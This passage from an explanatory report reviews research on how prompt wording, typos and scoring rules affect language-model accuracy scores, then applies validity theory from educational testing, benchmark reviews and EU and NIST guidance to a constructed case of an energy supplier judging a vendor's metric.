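Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the problem lies largely in the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and kept the questions unchanged. In the multiple-choice tests, the templates differed in their instructions, whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and how they asked for the answer.

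The researchers scored most of the results both with traditional rules and with a grader model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each reply matched the reference. The traditional rules included comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options, and word-level F1, which gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the traditional rule ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. Guessing would give about 25%, so with some templates the rule probably failed to detect the model's answers at all. With the grader, Gemma 2 averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across templates.

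The paper's text also gives a range of 17 points for the grader's scores. That can't be right, because 12 scores that span 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, and the tables show a standard deviation of about 0.5 with two different graders. The smaller figure is more credible.

Rankings also became more stable. The next table gives the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates.

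| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | Grader model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the four models often changed rank even with the grader. Adding three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, perhaps because they were easy to tell apart from the open ones.

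A scoring rule can work as well as a grader if it recognises different forms of the same answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the scoring software treated equivalent formulas as equal, and the correlation was 0.96 for both the rule and the grader.

Hua and colleagues also asked three students to check one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Questions always right or always wrong |
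|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

The researchers take these figures as further evidence that templates hardly matter, but in the other 27% of cases, whether the model got the question right depended on the template. Random choices are unlikely to explain this, since the models always chose the most probable next word. On MATH, the templates also contained different worked examples, so more than the wording changed. The 73% also includes questions that a model got wrong every time.

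The ARC-Challenge results show that average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. Gemma 2's accuracy varied by only half a point across templates, yet 7 of the 50 questions checked changed between right and wrong. The questions it gained from one template to another roughly offset the ones it lost.

This study gives a buyer who has only a typo-based score a reason to check the scoring rule first. If the vendor used exact match or F1, a poor result may be partly due to correct replies being marked down for their unexpected form. But even a sound typo test normally uses the same template throughout, so the buyer should still retest after editing the assistant's instructions.

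### Typos and paraphrases on the same questions

Brittlebench allows a direct comparison between typos and paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of each question, one with different vocabulary, one with a different sentence structure, and one rewritten freely. The last column of the table uses whichever kind of paraphrase gave the lowest accuracy.

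| Model | Original accuracy | Change with typos | Change with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 points | −0.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 points | −5.7 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 points | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | −9.3 points | −1.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 points | −0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | −7.1 points | +1.9 points |
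| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 points | +1.8 points |

GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B each lost 9.3 points when tested with typos. When tested with paraphrases, GPT-5 lost up to 5.7 points, while Llama gained at least 1.8. A buyer who had only the typo results would have considered them equally robust. Across all eight models, the correlation between the typo and paraphrase score changes is only about 0.27, although eight models are too few to estimate it well.

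Typos hurt every model more than paraphrases did, but this result depends on how many typos the test contains. By default, the software gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than most customers would produce. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have been easier than real queries because they were neatly written. GPT-5's drop of 5.7 points is very uncertain. Resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points.

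Even different kinds of spelling noise affected models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when the software inserted runs of extra spaces, more than it lost to typos. GPT-5 lost 4.5 points to the spaces, about half what it lost to typos. A buyer comparing scores from two vendors should therefore check that both tests used the same perturbations at the same intensity.

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts even one swap between neighbours, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the stable rankings Lunardi and colleagues found. For paraphrases, the average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.84 and 0.89. Swapping one pair of neighbours among six models gives 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.89, so the typical change was about two such swaps or slightly more.

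### What the Brittlebench variance figures mean

Romanou and colleagues also report that perturbations accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models' results, and for more than a quarter in the commercial models'. To calculate this, they gave each answer a score *Y* of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then split the variance into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

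*V*<sub>item</sub> is the variance between questions, after averaging each question's score over all its versions. *V*<sub>prompt</sub> is the average variance between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is *V*<sub>prompt</sub> divided by the total variance.

The two constructed systems from the earlier paraphrase test illustrate the calculation. System A got 80 questions right in all five wordings and 20 wrong in all five. System B got 50 right in all five wordings and the other 50 right in three of the five.

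| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| *V*<sub>item</sub> | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| *V*<sub>prompt</sub> | 0 | 0.12 |
| Brittleness score | 0% | 75% |

A system can make few mistakes and still have a high brittleness score. If a third system got 98 questions right in every wording and the other two right in three of the five wordings, its accuracy would be 99.2%, but its brittleness score would be about 60%. The score would be high because nearly all the questions would be easy for the system, leaving little variance between questions.

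The published scores combine typos, spaces, quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases, so a reader can't tell how much of the variance comes from paraphrasing. They are also only upper limits, since they include random variation. A buyer should ask for accuracy under each kind of perturbation instead.

### Smaller models, embeddings and search

Navarro Carranza found larger drops than most in Brittlebench. He tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 school science questions, with each model answering paraphrases written by the other. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. The largest drop was on the easier questions, where Mistral 7B went from 84% to 74%.

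A newer model of similar size, Qwen3 8B, lost only 0.6 points in Brittlebench. Part of the difference may come from Navarro Carranza's rigid answer format and from flaws in his paraphrases, since GPT-4o writes much better than a 7-billion-parameter model. His results are therefore weak evidence of what a careful paraphrase test would find.

Frank and Afli tested embedding models of the kind used in document search. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of five models by an average of 2.7 points across seven kinds of English task. The largest drop, 5.8 points, was on a task that sorts banking queries by what the customer wants. The energy supplier's software would do a similar task if it had to recognise payment-hardship queries and send them to staff. On the two tasks most like document search, the average drops were only 1.2 and 1.3 points.

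The size of the effect depended on how freely the paraphraser rewrote the text. In an early comparison of three paraphrasers, the one that changed the most words caused the largest drops for four of the five embedding models. Two studies can therefore report different sensitivity for the same model because one used paraphrases that changed more of the wording.

Average accuracy can also hide inconsistency in an assistant that searches for documents. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions had little effect on the average accuracy of such a system built on Llama 3.1 8B, but often changed which documents the search returned. Giving the model the same documents each time made its answers more consistent, but some variation remained. A vendor's typo test on the model alone leaves out the search, so the vendor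 would need to test the whole assistant.

### Frontier and reasoning models

Tests on more recent models are mostly small, and are often side checks in papers about something else. *PersistBench* (2026), which examines whether models misuse what they remember about a user, reworded 50 cases to check that the failures didn't depend on particular phrases. In one of the tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. Gemini's change is a net difference of four cases out of 50, though more than four may have changed, some in each direction.

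*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checked its paraphrases more strictly. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts that ask a model to choose what to deal with first, and two other models rejected 23 of the rewrites for reasons such as a changed meaning or too little change in wording. The researchers detected no reliable shift in four models' decisions on the remaining 262. They caution that other rewordings might still have an effect. The prompts also tested the models' priorities rather than their factual accuracy.

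The results are less reassuring in *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which uses a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but are meant to cause factual errors. Larger and stronger models generally made fewer errors on any one paraphrase, but they still failed on some questions when the researchers scored each question by its worst paraphrase. The tested models included GPT-5.

These failure rates would poorly predict how often the assistant fails with ordinary customers, who don't choose their words to confuse it. The study also counts only questions that a model first answered correctly, so a paraphrase can make the result worse but never better. Such a test is more useful for finding dangerous cases. A good typo score doesn't rule them out, since a search for the worst wording covers far more than misspellings.

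A ranking can also appear sensitive to wording when something else has changed. In *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 77 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74 on paraphrased questions, ahead of the researchers' own search system at 66. The paper reports this as a change in ranking, but the paraphrases were of simple questions outside the main comparison, so both the questions and their wording had changed. Claude Opus 4.7 also drafted the paraphrases, and the researchers warn that this may have helped it.

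Reasoning does not reliably make models more robust. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer questions with typos, missing short words or extra spaces. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the average accuracy loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 arithmetic word problems. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 42% to 90% on the clean versions, but typos lowered it to 70%.

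The evidence on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to paraphrasing is mixed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that use images and a written instruction to score how well a task is going. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more stable across rewordings of the instruction, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable. Within a model family, larger models tended to be more sensitive to wording. This task is very different from answering customers' questions, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a larger model or a reasoning mode will fix sensitivity to wording.

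### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things.

| Study | What changed | Effect on average accuracy | Effect on individual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | Questions | Lower for most models, by perhaps 1 to 5 points on average | 15% to 30% drew more than one answer |
| Hua and colleagues | Templates | Standard deviation of 0.5 to 2 points on ARC-Challenge, with a grader | 27% changed between right and wrong |
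| Romanou and colleagues | Questions (paraphrases only) | From a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 1.9 | No separate figure for paraphrases |
| Navarro Carranza | Questions | Loss of 6 to 10 points | Changes in both directions, mostly for the worse |

The two percentages for individual questions aren't directly comparable. Hua and colleagues used 12 versions of each prompt, twice as many as Lunardi and colleagues, which gives answers more chances to change. But Lunardi and colleagues would count a switch from one wrong option to another as inconsistent, while Hua and colleagues would not.

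Rigid scoring explains much of the variation between templates, because a new template can change the form of the reply. It explains the results of Lunardi and colleagues less convincingly, because they asked for the answer in the same form every time. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that rewording the instructions didn't change their models' answers. That fits the argument that templates matter less than earlier work suggested, but it doesn't show how much the wording of the question matters.

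Whether prompt sensitivity is "real" depends partly on the purpose of the test. Suppose rewording the supplier's 100 questions turns ten right answers into wrong ones and eight wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by only two points, which would hardly affect a forecast of the number of complaints. But 18 questions now have a different result, and a customer asking one of them would get a right or wrong answer depending on how they phrased it.

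### Wordings from real users

None of these experiments collected different wordings of the same question from a system's users. The closest is a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, which Romanou and colleagues cite. It found that models consistently did worse on instructions that people had paraphrased, but these were test instructions rather than customers' queries.

*Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) tries to fill the gap by using a language model to imitate different kinds of people. One example starts from a question about antibiotics and nausea. The scores, from 0 to 1, rate the first ten results from each of two search systems, one that matches words and one that uses embeddings.

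| Wording | Word matching | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary paraphrase: "What to do when antibiotics make you queasy" | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Non-native speaker: "What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick" | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Child: "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The ordinary paraphrase improved the results of both systems, while the imitation of a non-native speaker made both much worse. A test with only the ordinary paraphrase would have missed this decline. The child's version is less useful as a paraphrase because it no longer mentions antibiotics, so the right results may be different.

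This is a single example, and a language model simulated the non-native speaker. But if the energy supplier's real second-language speakers fared as badly, neither a typo score nor an average over neat machine-generated paraphrases would show it.

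## Deciding whether a metric is valid for a given use

The energy supplier now has two accuracy figures for the same assistant, 90.75% from the vendor's test and 79% from its own customers' queries. Both were calculated correctly, but a metric can be valid for one use and invalid for another.

Educational and psychological testers developed this view long before companies sold language models, and machine learning has borrowed much of their vocabulary.

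### Messick and Kane

Testers traditionally recognised three kinds of validity. A test had content validity if its questions covered the right material, criterion validity if its scores predicted an outcome such as job performance, and construct validity if it measured the abstract quality it was meant to measure, such as mathematical ability. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected that this view treated the three as separate and interchangeable and left out what happens when people act on the scores.

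Messick argued for a single judgement of validity based on all the evidence, and said that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". The meaning people give to a score and the action they base on it have to be valid. Scores also depend on who takes the test and in what setting, so nobody can settle their meaning once for all groups and settings.

Messick describes two main threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test misses something important, as the vendor's test set did by including no questions about moving house. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to the quality being measured affects the scores. A knowledge test can demand so much reading that poor readers lose marks for things they know, and a reading test can be too easy for candidates who have already seen the passage. Similarly, an exact-match rule penalises a language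 model that answers correctly in its own words, and test items that leaked into the training data inflate the model's score.

Messick also lists six aspects of validity, which translate fairly easily into questions about a vendor's metric:

| Aspect | Question about the metric |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the test items cover the real work? |
| Substantive | Does the model work out its answers, or recall the test items? |
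| Structural | Does the way of combining the marks suit what the score should describe? |
| Generalisability | Does the score hold for other tasks, users and settings? |
| External | Does the score relate to other measures and outcomes as it should? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? |

Some specialists complained that the consequential aspect overloads the concept of validity. Messick replied that value judgements had always been part of testing and that his framework only makes them explicit. He also didn't claim that every harmful result makes a test invalid. If a group gets low scores because the test measures something irrelevant, the test is at fault, but if the scores are accurate, the harm is a matter for policy.

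The arguments have continued, and *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) compares the participants to zealots and heretics. It also quotes the testing profession's official *Standards*, which define validity similarly to the definition given at the start.

Kane developed a more practical version, the argument-based approach. The user of a score sets out every inference and assumption that leads from the test-taker's performance to the decision, then checks that the argument is complete and each step is plausible. A clearly stated use with good evidence behind it counts as valid, while one that is vague or relies on a doubtful inference does not. For the energy supplier, an argument from the vendor's score to a launch might have four steps:

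1. The scoring rule marked the answers correctly.
2. The assistant would score about the same on other questions of the vendor's kind.
3. It would also score about the same on the queries that the supplier's customers send.
4. An assistant with that accuracy is good enough to reply without supervision.

In the constructed example, the argument fails at step 3, and better evidence for the other steps can't repair it.

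According to Messick, Kane illustrated his approach in 1992 with a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and examined seven assumptions behind it. Messick noticed that none of the seven addressed whether it was acceptable for students to make up for weakness in some algebra skills with strength in others, as the test's total score allowed. In the vendor's average, good answers about billing make up for bad ones about payment hardship in the same way.

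### From exams to machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which extends their approach to automated tests of AI agents, says they showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine grader models. It associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven components, including hypothesis validity, which is whether the measurements support what people already have good reason to believe. If the supplier deleted its price list from the assistant's documents and the accuracy score for tariff questions rose, the metric would have low hypothesis validity.

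The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the justification it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts accuracy on questions from linear algebra textbooks, which a researcher can measure directly, with "mathematical reasoning", for which such questions are only a proxy. Keller, Steed and Bergman make a similar distinction in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST blog post, and add that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured.

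### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the creators of language-model benchmarks support their claims. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, screening by GPT-4o mini left 522, and a manual check left 445. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored what it was meant to measure.

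| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that they measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

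Bean and colleagues found at least one weakness in nearly every paper they reviewed. When a paper gave a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases, as with "harmlessness". In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the test items came from readily available data.

The percentages are approximate because two reviewers independently assessed only 46 of the papers, and their agreement, adjusted for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it gives only indirect evidence about vendors' metric suites.

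Bean and colleagues closely examine GSM8K, a widely used set of multi-step school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but think its creators should have explained more clearly how these relate to logical reasoning in general. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. A buyer could therefore use a GSM8K score as rough evidence of a model's ability in school mathematics, but would need much more evidence to conclude that the model reasons well about contracts.

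### Writing down the claim

Before looking at the score, the supplier should write down what it needs the score to show. "The assistant is accurate" is too vague for any result to contradict it. A usable claim specifies the system, the queries, the required level and the decision:

> Using our documents, the assistant correctly answers at least 85% of the billing and tariff queries that customers type into the help box this winter, so it can reply without a staff member reading the answer first.

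The supplier should also decide in advance which results would make it abandon the claim. Otherwise it may be tempted to explain away a bad result, especially if it has already announced a launch date.

### Evidence for and against the claim

To check coverage, the supplier can compare the vendor's test items with the query log, topic by topic. It would count against the claim if a topic with a tenth of the traffic were missing, or if the test had too few items about queries where a mistake does serious harm. A topic that is covered can still have gaps. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score on AIME wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The supplier should also check whether the vendor's billing questions use round figures, because real bills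 seldom do.

The supplier can check the scoring by running the metric on a few dozen replies that staff have already judged, including correct answers in unusual wording and wrong answers that look correct. The metric fails if it often scores wrong replies above correct ones, as F1 did when a reply left out the word "not". A grader model needs the larger comparison with staff verdicts described earlier. The supplier also has to check the averaging, since a good average can hide poor results on one topic.

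Stability is the easiest property to test, though a stable score can still be wrong. The supplier only has to run the metric again without changing anything. If five runs on the same assistant give scores between 88% and 92%, a two-point difference between two assistants, each tested once, is no reason to prefer either. If individual answers matter, the supplier should also repeat the test with reworded queries, since rewording can change answers even when the ranking of models stays much the same.

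The score should also correlate strongly with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and weakly with measures of different things (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both tests to 56 AI benchmarks. For the supplier, the metric's scores should correlate strongly with the staff's verdicts on the same replies and weakly with reply length. If length predicted the scores better than the verdicts did, the metric would not be measuring accuracy. Agreement between two automatic metrics is weaker evidence, because they may share a grader model or an outdated reference answer.

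Predictive evidence links the score to outcomes the supplier cares about, such as whether a customer has to ask again within a week. If high-scoring topics lead to as many repeat queries as low-scoring ones, the metric doesn't predict that outcome. But a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask again, so the supplier should also follow up on some of the cases that seem to have ended well. *Measurement Without Validity* cites research by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people use them to justify.

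The supplier also has to consider what happens when people try to raise the score. If it offered its developers a bonus for a higher F1, they could earn it by shortening replies, and might cut the warning about an exit fee. This can happen without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to improve their results on the same benchmark, they tend to keep the techniques that suit it. The warning sign is that the vendor's score keeps rising while accuracy on local queries does not. To detect this, the supplier needs a set of queries that neither the vendor nor its own developers use for tuning.

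### Choosing, certifying and detecting a decline

A company might use an accuracy metric to choose between models, to certify that a system reaches a minimum level, or to detect a decline after launch. Each use depends on a different aspect of the score.

| Use | What the score must get right | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between models | Their order | The level, if the error is similar for every model |
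| Certifying a minimum level | Whether accuracy is above the minimum | The order of systems that are clearly above it |
| Detecting a decline | Changes in one system over time | The level, if the error stays constant |

A metric that overstates every model's accuracy by ten points can still be used to pick the best one, but using it for certification will pass systems that should fail. A careful local sample of 400 queries can show whether the assistant meets a minimum that isn't too close to its true accuracy. But even with a second sample of 400 six months later, the supplier would often miss a three-point decline, because the margin of error on the difference would be almost six points.

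In another constructed example, the vendor has released five versions of its model, and the supplier has tested each on its own queries.

| Version | Vendor's metric | Local accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 76% | 8 points |
| 2 | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
| 3 | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| 4 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 5 | 92% | 79% | 13 points |

To find out whether the vendor's metric puts the versions in the right order, the supplier can calculate a rank correlation. From lowest to highest, the vendor's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The local ranks are 1, 3.5, 2, 5 and 3.5, because versions 2 and 5 tie for third and fourth place. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is

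$$\rho = \frac{6.5}{\sqrt{10 \times 9.5}} \approx 0.67.$$

The numerator multiplies each version's two distances from the average rank and adds up the results. The 10 is the sum of the squared distances for the vendor's ranks, and the 9.5 is the sum for the local ranks.

Five versions are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.67 from chance. If the vendor's order were unrelated to local accuracy, a correlation at least this high would occur about 13% of the time, and one at least this strong in either direction about 27% of the time. With five versions and no ties, only a perfect correlation would pass the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, while with ten, 0.67 would just pass. Much of the correlation also comes from version 1, which is last on both measures. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.32. The supplier therefore doesn't yet have good evidence on whether the vendor's metric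 is useful for choosing between versions.

The local figures also have sampling error. If each came from a separate sample of 400 queries, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about 5.7 points, which is more than the four points between the best and worst. Testing every version on the same 400 queries would reduce that margin, to about three points if two versions got different verdicts on 10% of the queries. Version 4 would then be clearly better than version 1, but not clearly better than version 5.

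If the supplier chose by the vendor's metric, it would pick version 5, which is at most slightly worse than version 4 on local queries. That mistake would do little harm unless version 5 cost more. A supplier that paid extra to move from version 2 to version 5 would gain six points on the vendor's metric without improving results on its own queries.

The evidence against the vendor's metric is much clearer for certification. Suppose the supplier requires 85% accuracy. Versions 2 to 5 all pass by the vendor's metric, but none passes on local queries, where even version 4's interval of about 76% to 84% lies below the requirement. Subtracting a fixed amount from the vendor's score wouldn't solve this, because the difference between that score and local accuracy varies between 7 and 13 points. Every version could be unfit to launch even if the metric ranked them perfectly, as would happen if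 their local accuracies were 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, with a rank correlation of 1.

The vendor's metric also looks poorly suited to detecting a decline after an update. It rose with every release, while local accuracy fell by a point from version 2 to version 3 and again from version 4 to version 5, though drops that small could be chance. The tariff change described earlier is a more serious problem, since the vendor's score would have stayed at 90.75% while customers got wrong prices. The same test could work well for a narrower purpose. For example, if a developer accidentally deleted half of the assistant's instructions, a nightly run on the vendor's questions might reveal it by the next morning.

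The difference between the two scores may be growing because the vendor is tuning its model to its own test, or because each version improved on questions that the supplier's customers rarely ask. Either way, the supplier would be wrong to assume that another two-point gain on the vendor's metric means a two-point gain for its customers.

### Cost and comparability

A manager could object that full validation takes too much work. If two people each write a reference answer for each of 400 queries, at five minutes per answer, they need about 67 hours in total to check local accuracy alone. Few companies will collect every kind of evidence for every metric.

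The usual approach is to require more evidence when mistakes could do more harm. If staff will check every reply before it goes out, the vendor's score and 50 to 100 local queries may be enough. If the assistant will advise households that depend on powered medical equipment without staff review, the supplier needs a separate sample of those households' queries in several wordings and some evidence of what customers did after getting a reply. The supplier can also reduce the validation work by limiting what the assistant is used for, for instance by launching it for billing questions alone.

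Messick accepts that some evidence may be impossible to get, for example because the samples are too small or the outcome data is unreliable. The user must then rely more on other evidence and make a convincing case that it is enough. For deciding what to collect first, he cites criteria from the psychologist Lee Cronbach, including how uncertain a point is, how much a study would reveal about it, what the study would cost, and how much it would help people agree. By those criteria, the supplier should start by comparing the vendor's questions with its own log, because the comparison is cheap and a bad mismatch could show that the metric is unsuitable before anyone writes a reference answer.

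He also recommends weighing a proposed use of a test against the alternatives. The supplier might find it cheaper to have staff answer queries about payment hardship than to prove that the assistant can.

Another objection is that local tests make results impossible to compare across companies. If one company measures 79% on its queries and another measures 85% on different ones, nobody can tell whether the second has the better assistant. Allowing such comparisons was one of the main attractions of predefined metrics. The best reply is to use a shared metric alongside a local one. The supplier can use the vendor's metric to rule out weak candidates and its own queries to test the rest. If it records both scores for every model it tests, it will eventually have enough pairs to measure how well the vendor's metric predicts local accuracy.

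### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy level and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

The obligation does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

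The energy supplier's assistant is probably not a high-risk system, since it only answers customers' questions. Under the Omnibus, a system used solely for user assistance unrelated to safety is not a "safety component", one of the categories that can make a system high-risk. The exception doesn't cover systems whose failure would endanger health or safety, so the supplier should take legal advice before letting the assistant answer questions about medical equipment.

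Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a particular metric or test set, so the buyer of a high-risk system should question its declared accuracy as closely as any other score a vendor supplies.

### NIST's guidance

NIST's guidance on evaluation is voluntary. NIST published AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing*, reports that the draft asks evaluators to:

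- state what they want to measure and how they will use the results
- document whether each benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy
- report the uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals
- qualify their claims and avoid applying results beyond the benchmark's intended scope

The draft's principles include comparability across models and external validity, meaning relevance to real-world use. A single test may not achieve both, which is another reason to keep a shared metric and a local one. NIST also considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with verifiable answers that don't change over time. Questions about a standing charge fit that description until the charge changes, but conversations with customers who are struggling to pay fit it much less well.

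AI 800-3, a companion document from NIST on the statistics, demonstrates generalized linear mixed models using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate each question's difficulty as well as each language model's performance, and in many cases they estimate uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to the approach described here. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST released the draft, AI 200-2, in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. The draft sets out a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. According to an article in Corporate Compliance Insights, the organisation first states those objectives, then decides what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean.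 The article also describes organisations that have become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

The guidance from the International Network does not cover how to interpret results. A company could follow it carefully, get a sound score, and still have to work out for itself whether the score justifies a launch.
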